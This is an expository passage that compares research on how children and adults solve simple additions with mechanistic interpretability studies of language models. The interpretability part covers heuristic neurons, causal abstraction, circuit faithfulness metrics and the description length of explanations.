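Siegler later described development as a series of overlapping waves. Each strategy becomes more common and then less common, but children use several at any age. *Materials count* describes the usual progression in addition, from counting out both numbers to counting on from one of them, and then to memory and decomposition, such as solving 4 + 7 as 4 + 6 + 1. These are not separate stages, since Siegler and Campbell point out that the same child often changes strategy between two occasions only minutes apart.

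Siegler and Jenkins studied how a new strategy appears by giving seven problems a day, for about 30 sessions, to four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the min procedure. Seven of the nine children discovered it. Siegler and Jenkins later introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are very hard to solve by counting from one. Within two sessions, min counting rose from 15 to 65 percent of the trials on which children counted. The children kept using it when the problems became easier again.

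The 1984 model could choose between strategies but not invent them. Shrager and Siegler's later simulation, *SCADS*, does both. It discovers the same addition strategies as children, in the same order, and at first uses a new one only on a narrow range of problems. Like children, it also makes discoveries without trial and error and without having failed first. This match shows that simple processes are enough to produce children's behaviour, but not that children use those processes.

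### Do adults remember small sums or count very fast?

In Groen and Parkman's data, adults' response times rose by only about 20 milliseconds for each increase of one in the smaller number. Silent counting takes about 150 milliseconds per number, so the researchers ruled out counting on every trial. They suggested that adults recall nearly all small sums but count on the roughly 5 percent of trials where memory fails. At the children's speed of 410 milliseconds per count, this mixture of strategies would make the average response time rise linearly, by 0.05 × 410, or 20.5 milliseconds, for each increase of one.

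Other researchers attributed the rise to differences in how easily people recall each sum. LeFevre and colleagues (1996) asked 16 adults how they had solved each of the 100 single-digit additions. The adults reported using memory on more than 80 percent of small sums, but on only 47 percent of sums above 10, excluding ties such as 6 + 6. Much of the extra time on larger sums therefore came from slower procedures. But even when they reported using memory, the adults took somewhat longer on larger problems.

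Barrouillet and Thevenot argue that most adults don't recall even the smallest sums from memory. They analysed the response times of 91 adults who solved each addition of two numbers from 1 to 4 six times. Excluding ties such as 2 + 2, response times rose by about 20 milliseconds for each increase of one in the sum, and the sum predicted average response times well (r = 0.89). Times for reading digits aloud showed almost no such rise. They propose that people move rapidly along a mental number line or number sequence, first to one number and then onwards by the other, without silently saying each number. Earlier work had estimated that people can recall items from a newly learned word list in about 40 milliseconds each, so 20 milliseconds per step on a very familiar sequence may be possible.

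The averages also combine different patterns, so a single 20-millisecond counting step does not describe everyone. Fifteen participants did not slow meaningfully as either number grew, and they were the fastest, as expected if they recalled the answers from memory. Forty-four slowed with increases in both numbers, and the other 32 with increases in only one. People with high working-memory scores slowed by 8 milliseconds for each increase of one in the sum, compared with 26 milliseconds for those with low scores.

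In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) extended the study to larger numbers and argued that fast counting works only with numbers up to 4, because people can't hold more items in attention at once. Chen and Campbell disputed this boundary. They excluded sums of 10, which people find unusually easy, and sums of 9, which might benefit from being close to 10. They also argued that a memory model produces the same slowing on very small sums, because stored facts interfere with one another during recall.

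Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, reply that the boundary disappears only if one leaves out those sums. For problems with sums from 7 to 10, excluding the very small problems, the average slope was −5 milliseconds, and it was still only 1 millisecond without the sums of 10. The interference model predicts that people slow down on these problems too. This result is a real difficulty for that model, but a different memory model might not have it.

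The best evidence that people recall simple sums from memory comes from practice experiments. Someone who solves 4 + 3 by counting also practises the steps for 4 + 1 and 4 + 2, so all three should become faster. Campbell and Chen, in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, tested this in three experiments with 108 people and found no transfer. Practice did transfer in a similar task with letters, such as B + 3 = E, where people do count. These results fit the view that people store the answer to each sum separately. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, argues that the evidence for pure recall is still not conclusive.

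People's own reports can't settle the dispute, because very fast counting might feel like remembering. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* reports that activity in an area of the parietal lobe responds more strongly to the size of very small additions as children get older, and interprets this as a sign that counting has become automatic. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023), in *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, conclude that whether children rely on fast counting or memory depends on both their expertise and the size of the problem.

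### The adaptive toolbox

*Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (Gigerenzer, Todd and the ABC Research Group, 1999) generalises the idea of choosing among strategies. It describes the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each suited to certain situations. Each heuristic in the toolbox has rules for where to look for information, when to stop and how to decide. For example, "take the best" compares two options on the most reliable cue first and moves on to the next cue only if they are equal. To judge which of two cities is larger, someone might first ask whether either is a national capital and, if only one is, stop there and choose the capital.

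Ignoring the remaining cues saves effort and, in some environments, can even improve accuracy, because a rule that weighs many cues may fit chance patterns in a small sample. The theory therefore also needs an account of how people select the right tool for the environment, and Siegler's models provide a detailed one for arithmetic. These models cover more than heuristics, since the same repertoire includes both vague memories of the answer and min counting, a correct procedure for any two whole numbers.

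### One strategy per trial, many rules per answer

People mostly use one strategy on each problem, though they sometimes try to remember the answer before they start counting. In Nikankin and colleagues' account of language models, many heuristic neurons contribute to every answer at once. Psychologists can therefore separate a child's strategies by sorting the trials, but sorting prompts would not separate a model's heuristics in the same way. This contrast applies to whole strategies, since several stored answers may also compete at once when a person tries to remember one.

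Averages can mislead in studies of language models as well as studies of people. In Singh and colleagues' knockout experiment on Othello-GPT, the average drop in a legal move's logit was too small by itself to cut the move's probability by 90%, but in about a third of cases its probability fell by more than 90%.

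## Whether heuristics and algorithms can be told apart in principle

To call a group of neurons a heuristic ensemble is to assume that it differs from a compact algorithm running in parallel. In the online discussion of the 2024 Othello results, one reader questioned this assumption. The argument has four steps:

1. A network with a fixed number of layers can't work through a long problem one step at a time.
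2. It therefore has to make many checks side by side.
3. Each unit makes one of these checks, using part of the input or the results of earlier checks.
4. Anyone who inspects the units one by one will see a collection of local checks, even if the network as a whole carries out a compact algorithm.

An ordinary program that finds the legal moves in Othello might consist of a few nested loops. When it runs, the processor makes a long series of small checks, and only the order of the checks reflects the loops. If a machine made all the checks at once, there would be no order to reflect them.

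### An adder made of local checks

The reader's example was a circuit that adds binary numbers in a fixed number of layers. Column addition has to wait for each carry before it can finish the next column. The circuit avoids the wait by computing every carry directly from the two numbers a and b. There is a carry into place i if both numbers have a 1 at some lower place j, and at least one of them has a 1 at every place in between:

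cᵢ = OR, over all j < i, of [aⱼ AND bⱼ AND (aₖ OR bₖ) for every k between j and i]

With gates that accept any number of inputs, the circuit needs no more layers for long numbers than for short ones. For numbers from 0 to 3, which have two binary digits, it works like this:

| Gate | Rule | 3 + 1 (11 + 01) | 2 + 1 (10 + 01) |
|--|--|--|--|
| P | a₀ AND b₀ | 1 | 0 |
| Q | a₁ AND b₁ | 0 | 0 |
| R | a₁ OR b₁ | 1 | 1 |
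| S | P AND R | 1 | 0 |
| Ones digit | Exactly one of a₀ and b₀ is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos digit | An odd number of a₁, b₁ and P are 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours digit | Q OR S | 1 | 0 |

The results are 100, which is 4, and 011, which is 3.

Gate Q is on when both numbers are at least 2, and gate S is on when both are odd and at least one is 3. Someone labelling these gates the way neurons in Llama 3 8B were labelled would call Q a range heuristic and S a mixture of range and parity. Of the 16 possible problems, six have a sum of at least 4. Q covers four of these and S covers three, with 3 + 3 covered by both. Together the gates cover all six and no other problems.

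Q and S never turn on the fours digit by mistake, whereas the A4 neuron in Othello-GPT sometimes pushes squares towards the wrong owner, and later layers have to correct it. But such errors don't settle whether a network uses heuristics or an algorithm, because circuits for harder problems often contain false branches that other parts suppress. The argument therefore shows that looking at single units can't distinguish heuristics from algorithms. It doesn't show that the rules in a particular network fit together as well as the adder's gates do.

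### One short program for every size

A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding longer numbers takes a larger circuit. Computer scientists therefore study families of circuits, with one member for each input size. Without further conditions, the members could have nothing in common. A family could even solve the halting problem, which no program can solve, if the circuit for size n had the right answer for the n-th program built in.

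Complexity theory excludes such families by requiring uniformity, which means that a single program can generate the circuit for any size. The formula for the carries is the core of such a program. On this view, an algorithm for a parallel machine is a finite description that produces the right circuit for every size.

Uniformity cannot distinguish a heuristic from an algorithm in a single network of fixed size, because some program can always print that network weight by weight. Researchers can still apply the idea by training networks of several sizes and checking whether one description covers them all. In modular addition, for example, the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. Researchers can also look for a family inside one network, such as the 60 squares on which an Othello player can move, and check whether one rule generates the neurons for every square.

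A transformer is uniform in the sense that it applies the same weights to prompts of any length. This uniformity is weak, because the transformer's description includes billions of weights and nothing guarantees correct answers at every length.

### Five criteria and four adders

Several criteria could separate algorithms from heuristics. To compare them, take four ways of adding two numbers from 0 to 63:

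- A lookup table stores all 4,096 sums.
- A parallel adder uses the carry formula with six binary digits.
- A Fourier adder rotates points on circles and works modulo 127, which is larger than any of the sums.
- A vote of approximate rules gets 97 percent of the sums right, the same share as Llama 3 8B on numbers up to 300.

| Criterion | Lookup table | Parallel adder | Fourier adder | Vote of approximate rules |
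|--|--|--|--|--|
| Right on the whole domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, about 123 errors |
| Short generating description | Yes, but the table grows very fast | Yes | Yes | Only if the rules follow a pattern |
| Parts serve many sums | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right beyond 63 | No | No | Only for sums up to 126 | Sometimes, if the rules still apply |
| Same operation whatever the numbers | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |

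Correctness puts the lookup table with the two adders. It also makes an algorithm with occasional noise count as a heuristic.

The lookup table is also a problem for the second criterion, because "for every a and b, store a + b" is a very short description of it. But the table is much larger than the parallel adder. Each additional binary digit multiplies the number of entries by four, so numbers up to 1,023 need over a million entries, while the parallel adder needs only 55 carry checks. A useful version of this criterion must therefore limit the size of the circuit as well as the length of the program that generates it.

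Reuse distinguishes a lookup table from both algorithms and heuristic ensembles, because each table entry applies to only one sum. But it doesn't distinguish an algorithm from a heuristic ensemble, since a single heuristic, such as a rule for results between 150 and 180, can apply to thousands of sums.

Behaviour beyond the training range depends mostly on how the numbers enter the network. The parallel adder has no input for a seventh binary digit, so it can't add 64 to anything. The Fourier adder can take 100 + 50 as input but returns 23, because it subtracts 127 from the sum. A fairer test uses sums that are within the training range but were left out of training. A table that stores only its training examples fails on these sums, while the other three methods can succeed.

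The last criterion draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between computation that depends on the specific content of a representation and computation that works the same way whatever the content. A lookup-table entry for 17 + 25 depends on those two numbers. In the Fourier adder, moving either input one step around the circle moves the answer one step, wherever the input started. This criterion is therefore the most useful one for telling a shared number code from separate range and remainder rules. It is less clear-cut for single units, since every gate in the parallel adder has fixed connections to particular digits.

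If an algorithm must be both correct and compact, with a limit on size, the two adders qualify and the other methods generally don't. But a set of rules can follow a simple pattern and still give wrong answers, and a large, irregular circuit can be correct on every input. Asking whether a network uses a heuristic ensemble or an algorithm therefore combines two questions, whether its method is correct and whether it is compact, and the answers may differ.

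### A definition that turns on one weight

Sasaki and colleagues give a formal definition of a heuristic in their study of measurements such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. A heuristic is a comparison rule f, based on simple cues, that disagrees with the correct rule g for at least one pair of quantities:

f(q₁, q₂) ≠ g(q₁, q₂) for some q₁ and q₂

"Choose the larger number" and "choose the larger unit" are both heuristics by this definition. Heuristic aggregation is a weighted sum of cues:

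A(q₁, q₂) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

Let c₁ be the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers and c₂ the difference between the logarithms of the two units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, c₁ is 1.96 and c₂ is −2. When both heuristics have a weight of 1, their sum is the quantity margin, here −0.04, so together they form a compact algorithm.

If the weight on the units falls to 0.9, the sum becomes 0.16 and the procedure wrongly chooses 110 cm. With a weight of 0.99, it gets this pair right but fails on 118 cm and 1.2 m. The definition therefore separates single rules sharply but doesn't separate ensembles from algorithms, because a small change in one weight can turn one into the other. It also treats a rule that fails once in a million cases like one that fails half the time.

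### Matching a network to an algorithm

Instead of judging rules one at a time, researchers can ask whether the network's internal steps match those of a proposed algorithm. The standard way to do so is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop into an account of what it means to implement an algorithm. It describes the algorithm as a set of variables and looks for a mapping τ from the network's activity to their values. The algorithm fits if

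τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. In other words, changing the network and then translating its state should give the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm.

One example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then compares the two results. In a small hand-built network, one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if x₁ and x₂ are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. Each neuron alone only detects that a particular input is larger, but B₁ can be read from the two together. Activation patching on both neurons together can then test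 whether they act as B₁ in the network.

In trained networks, variables seldom correspond to separate groups of neurons. Geiger and other colleagues earlier found no such groups in a network trained on this task, but the algorithm fitted the network once they rotated its activity space. Distributed alignment search, which Sasaki and colleagues used on measurements, learns such rotations.

Allowing translations raises the question of how complicated they may be. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task that computes B₁ and then gets the final answer directly from all four inputs. No unit represents B₂, but B₁ and the final answer together determine it, so a suitable translation recovers B₂ and the original algorithm fits this circuit too. Under that translation, setting B₁ by hand requires replacing whole functions in the circuit, not just changing the values of a few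 units.

### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the definition becomes empty if any invertible mapping is allowed, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every input leaves a distinct pattern of activity at every layer, that every output can still be reached from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order. The result holds because a sufficiently powerful mapping can run the algorithm itself, recovering the input from the activity and computing whatever intermediate values the algorithm needs.

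They found some of these mappings in experiments. On the task with two pairs, a non-linear mapping matched the algorithm in over 80 percent of swaps on a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next name should be Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. A non-linear mapping fitted it perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size, including two sizes that never learn the task.

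Restricting the mapping makes the test informative again. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's improvement. But there is no theoretical guarantee that models encode everything linearly, so a test restricted to linear mappings could miss an algorithm encoded another way. Even flexible mappings sometimes fail. One algorithm for the pairs task, which first copies the first object, stayed at about 50 percent with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear mapping.

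Limiting the mapping also doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, both fitted the network perfectly, with a total of 159 mappings. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they propose different steps or put the same steps in different places.

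As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number of interpretations fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, but only up to about four functions.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few tests that could rule out a wrong explanation, and testing addition on thousands of sums should rule out many more. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. So even if arithmetic neurons match one set of rules perfectly, they may also match another.

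### Explanations that predict new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem and keep the broad definition. They argue that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense even if the algorithm is not a good explanation of the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs and after further training.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the two relations, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. Failure would suggest that the supposed variable for "same" covers only faces. For networks, they cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict performance on altered tasks. For example, one task asks whether a price lies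 between two numbers, and the altered version changes the currency.

This reply handles the lookup table well. An unrestricted mapping could match column addition to a table of 4,096 sums, but the match would predict nothing about a sum missing from the table. However, the distinction now depends partly on which new cases matter to the researcher. Predictive success also comes in degrees, and a list of heuristics may predict a model's mistakes better than an algorithm that is always right.

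Errors also complicate the distinction. If a network follows an algorithm on every input except one, then under the strict definition it implements a different algorithm, with that exception built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it. That would justify describing some models as following a sound procedure with noise. But this description requires a reason to call the exceptions errors, and a rule that consistently favours the larger number does not provide one.

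### A real difference, a scale or a choice of level

The best evidence for a real difference between heuristics and algorithms comes from small networks. Partway through the training of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, an experimenter could remove the rotation method and keep much of the memorisation, so the two labels refer to different mechanisms.

The adjustable weights in the measurement example support using a scale instead, and Sutter and colleagues' results suggest one way to build it. An eight-layer non-linear mapping fitted the name-order algorithm to the larger Pythia model at every stage of training, while mappings with one or two layers worked only later in training. The complexity of the simplest mapping that works could therefore measure how directly a network carries out an algorithm, though the score would depend on which mappings the researcher counts as simple.

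Others would say the answer depends on the level of description. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels: what a system computes and why, the representations and procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. On this view, "the gates make local checks" and "the circuit adds with parallel carries" are both true, and the adder objection arises from confusing the parts with the procedure. Systems can still differ at the first two levels. A lookup table and an adder compute the same function by different procedures, while a vote that gets 3 percent of sums wrong computes a different function.

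Some participants in the Othello discussion suggested that the model may contain only heuristics, because overlapping rules could be close to the best procedure that eight layers allow. This is plausible for Othello but less so for arithmetic, where a parallel adder for numbers up to 300 needs only 45 carry checks and a few layers. Limited depth therefore can't by itself explain why a large model would use approximate rules. The reader who raised the adder asked instead whether training favours circuits that a short rule could generate, even though the rule itself isn't stored in the network. Weight decay favoured such circuits in modular addition, but nobody has shown that training does so in language models in general.

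Beckmann and Queloz treat a language model as a patchwork of mechanisms, so the contrast between heuristics and algorithms can be real even if neither label fits the whole model. They take understanding to be the grasp of connections, and distinguish three forms. A model has conceptual understanding if it links different descriptions of the same thing, and state-of-the-world understanding if it links things through facts. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that connects facts the model would otherwise have to memorise. These mechanisms can work in parallel with simple heuristics, which they consider an important difference from human thought.

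Written reasoning can show a similar mixture. In examples that Sasaki and colleagues looked at, a Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers often converted the units correctly, but for easy comparisons it sometimes just noted that one quantity was clearly larger.

If a language model is a patchwork of mechanisms, finding a compact circuit in it is not enough reason to trust its answers, because another mechanism may override the circuit. The patchwork view also assumes that researchers can tell the mechanisms apart. This is easiest when removing one leaves the others intact, and much harder when several share the same neurons.

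## How large a faithful explanation has to be

Researchers can ask how large an explanation of a model has to be whether or not heuristics and algorithms differ in kind. They usually count the components in a circuit, but the count depends on what they treat as a component and how they switch off the rest of the model, so counts from different studies are rarely comparable. Description length, the number of bits needed to state an explanation and correct its mistakes, puts different explanations on one scale but is harder to calculate.

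### From a ranking to a circuit size

To find out how large a circuit has to be, researchers rank a model's components by their estimated effect on a task. They then keep the top k components, ablate the rest and measure faithfulness for different values of k. The circuit's size is the smallest k that reaches a score they consider high enough.

The size of a faithful circuit depends on the faithfulness threshold. Nikankin and colleagues' six-head circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division, but their multiplication circuit reached only 0.90 with 20 heads. If they had required 0.95, they would have needed a larger circuit for multiplication but could have kept the other three.

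A size found this way is an upper limit, because a smaller set of components that the ranking missed might do just as well. For example, two components may have a large effect together but rank low when researchers test them one at a time.

### One circuit with many scores

Faithfulness itself depends on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every test that uses ablation:

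- the size of the units, such as attention heads, neurons or learned features
- whether to ablate a whole unit, one connection between two units or a full path from input to output
- the replacement value, which can be zero, an average, random noise or activity from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a run on an altered prompt
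- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues retested a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the circuit should produce "Mary". Its score is the gap between the two names' logits when the rest of the model is ablated, as a percentage of the gap in the full model. The original study reported 87 percent. Ablating connections instead of whole units raised the score substantially, while ablating at every token lowered it. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100 percent, and others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

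The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Dividing the average gaps gives 100 percent, but averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5. The GPT-2 circuit also scored substantially higher when Miller and colleagues averaged percentages. Its scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be close to 100 percent even if the circuit does not match the model on many prompts.

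More careful measurement would not remove all of this disagreement, because the choices partly define the task. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with its activity on another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out. Setting the activity to zero destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include it. Three automatic search methods recovered the reference circuit perfectly once the researchers matched it to the type of ablation the methods used.

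The size of the arithmetic circuits also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Nikankin and colleagues used averages over arithmetic prompts. These averages probably preserve the information that a number should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to include the parts of the model that recognise an arithmetic problem. Setting the activations to zero instead might require a larger circuit.

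### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The choice of unit can change a circuit's size by a factor of 100. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used four sentence templates, some with another noun between the subject and the verb.

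Circuits were about 100 times smaller when their units were neuron activations rather than coordinates of the MLP layers' output. A neuron's output vector usually changes most of the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so the effect of a few neurons is spread over thousands of coordinates. Arora and colleagues suspect that neurons are the better unit because the layer's non-linear function acts on each of them separately.

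With an improved method of ranking neurons, a circuit of about 200 was almost perfectly faithful. It also did well on completeness, which measures how much of the behaviour remains after ablating the circuit itself:

C(c) = (score with circuit c ablated − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

Completeness is ideally 0. This measure is especially useful for heuristic ensembles, because a circuit can be faithful without including all the rules that support an answer. If there are ten such rules and any five are enough, a circuit of five is perfectly faithful. Ablating it leaves the other five, which still produce the answer, so completeness is 1.

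The count of 200 neurons leaves out the attention heads, which keep working and have to carry information about the subject to the end of the sentence. Arora and colleagues also measured circuits by the connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 80 percent. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

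Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as small as neuron circuits. However, these features are not part of the model, so a full explanation has to include each feature's direction, which takes 4,096 numbers to specify, and account for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models to use few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

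One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

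The circuit for closing lists is small too, but it uses a heuristic. The model should close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model write only one bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets. A mechanism can therefore have a very short explanation and still give the wrong output on many inputs.

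These circuits were easier to understand than to find. The six main channels in the list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the circuit without examples of the task. They also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that doing this can hide overlapping functions.

### Why 3,200 neurons and 28 neurons are compatible

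The circuits in these studies leave very different parts of the model working:

| Study | Task | Reported size | What else keeps working |
|--|--|--|--|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B | 3,200 neurons per operation | The first 16 MLP layers and 6 to 20 attention heads |
| Feucht and colleagues | Addition in Llama 3.1 8B | 28 neurons | All attention heads and every MLP layer except layer 18 |
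| Arora and colleagues | Agreement in Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 neurons | All attention heads |
| Gao and colleagues | Closing strings in a sparse model | 12 nodes | Nothing that varies with the prompt |

Each of the two Llama models has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or 458,752 neurons in total. Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers and left all 229,376 neurons in the first 16 layers working. Their circuit has 232,576 neurons, slightly more than half of the model's total. In a separate test, about 1 percent of the neurons in the first layer were enough, so the early layers probably contain many neurons that aren't needed for arithmetic.

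Feucht and colleagues reduced only layer 18. The other 31 layers kept all 444,416 of their neurons, which could prepare the inputs for the 28 neurons and turn their output into an answer. The closest comparison is therefore between 28 and 200 neurons in a single layer, though the two teams selected them differently. Feucht and colleagues chose neurons whose output vectors point in the directions that carry the sum, whereas Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer's probability. A neuron that contributes to the answer in some other way could be among the 200 but not the 28.

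The studies also used different number ranges and metrics. Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy on numbers from 1 to 100, while Nikankin and colleagues measured the correct answer's logit on numbers up to 300. A direct comparison would keep the 28 neurons in layer 18 and the top 200 in each of the other 15 later layers of the same model, then measure accuracy on the same sums. If accuracy were lower than with 200 neurons kept in every later layer, the difference would come from the layer 18 neurons that the smaller set leaves out.

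### Counting bits instead of parts

A count of neurons treats a neuron with a simple rule like one whose behaviour takes pages to describe. Description length avoids this by adding two costs:

total length = bits for the explanation + bits for its corrections

The explanation and its corrections must together reproduce the target exactly. Suppose a rule predicts 1,000 yes-or-no answers and gets 10 wrong. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 cases out of 1,000, so identifying the mistakes takes 78 bits. Listing all the answers without the rule would take 1,000 bits. If the rule got half the answers wrong, identifying the mistakes would take 995 bits, and the rule would save almost nothing. Adding detail to an explanation reduces the total length only if it removes more bits from the corrections than it adds to the explanation.

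In Othello, a short rule can replace the long list of patterns that make a move legal. In each pattern, one of the player's own discs lies beyond the trapped discs, two to seven squares from the move. Along a line of eight squares, 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 pairs of squares are that far apart, which makes 168 patterns for each of the four directions along rows and columns. For each of the four diagonal directions, the number is 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 91. The total is

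4 × 168 + 4 × 91 = 1,036

Listing these patterns takes about 12 bits each (6 for the square, 3 for the direction and 3 for the number of trapped discs), or roughly 12,400 bits in all. One line of code can generate the same list by going through every square, direction and run length and keeping the combinations that fit on the board. Another clause could remove 76 patterns for the four central squares, where no move is possible because they start with discs on them. About 100 patterns had no matching neuron in Othello-GPT even under the looser threshold, and many of these may be the impossible ones.

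However, this line describes the game but not which neuron detects which pattern. Layers 4 to 6 of Othello-GPT have 6,144 neurons, so naming one takes nearly 13 bits. Naming one neuron for each pattern takes about 13,000 bits, slightly more than the list that the rule replaced. Some of these bits are arbitrary, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, does not change what the network does. A description could therefore number the neurons in any convenient order, but it would still have to state which patterns share a neuron and how strongly each neuron affects the move.

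The neurons' errors also lengthen the explanation. Even an F1 score of 0.99 allows about two mistakes for every 100 correct firings. The explanation must include a correction for each mistake unless it predicts when the neuron fails.

### Names, labels and weights

For the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B, it makes an enormous difference whether an explanation only names the neurons or also describes what they do. The later half of the model has 16 × 14,336 = 229,376 MLP neurons. Naming one takes about 18 bits, so 3,200 separate names would take 57,000. Since their order doesn't matter, a more efficient code needs only

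log₂ (number of ways to choose 3,200 from 229,376) ≈ 24,000 bits

This is 3 kilobytes, but it is useful only to someone who already has the model. Each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector, with 4,096 weights in each. At 16 bits per weight, the neurons take

3,200 × 3 × 4,096 × 16 ≈ 630 million bits

or about 79 megabytes. That is 26,000 times as long as the list of names, and it still leaves out the attention heads and the early layers.

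Labels such as "the sum is between 150 and 180" fall between these extremes. That label covers 5,146 of 90,601 prompts, and listing a neuron's strongest 5,146 prompts without it would take about 28,500 bits. If the label only just passes the 60 percent threshold, it wrongly includes 2,058 prompts and leaves out 2,058 that belong. Correcting these errors takes about 19,000 bits, so the label saves only a third. At a 95 percent match, corrections would take about 4,000 bits. These figures cover only which prompts activate the neuron most, and stating how strongly it fires on each would take more.

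Describing neurons by a shared pattern, such as the integral in modular addition or the single parameter behind a family of features, would save more bits than labeling each neuron separately. But the explanation would still have to include corrections wherever a neuron departs from the pattern.

### Task, behaviour and mechanism

Explanations of different things can have very different lengths, even when all of them concern addition in the same model:

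| What the explanation has to reproduce | Possible explanation | Approximate length |
|--|--|--|
| The right answers | A program for column addition | A few hundred bits |
| The model's answers to 90,601 additions, including mistakes | The program and a list of mistakes | 43,000 bits |
| How the 3,200 neurons turn their inputs into outputs | Their weights | 630 million bits |

The middle figure assumes that the model gets 97 percent of these additions right, which leaves about 2,700 mistakes. Identifying which additions it gets wrong takes about 17,600 bits, and stating which of the 601 possible sums it gave each time takes another 25,000. If most mistakes were off by exactly 10, as in GPT-J, stating the wrong answers would take very few bits. A rule that predicted where mistakes happen would reduce the number of bits needed to identify them. Reproducing the probability the model gives every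 possible answer, not just its top choice, would take far more bits.

A perfect description of a model's behaviour does not determine its mechanism, because networks that work differently can give the same answers. An explanation of the mechanism must also predict what happens when researchers ablate or patch the model's components. The last figure in the table is only the size of a copy of the weights, so a good explanation of how these neurons work could be much shorter.

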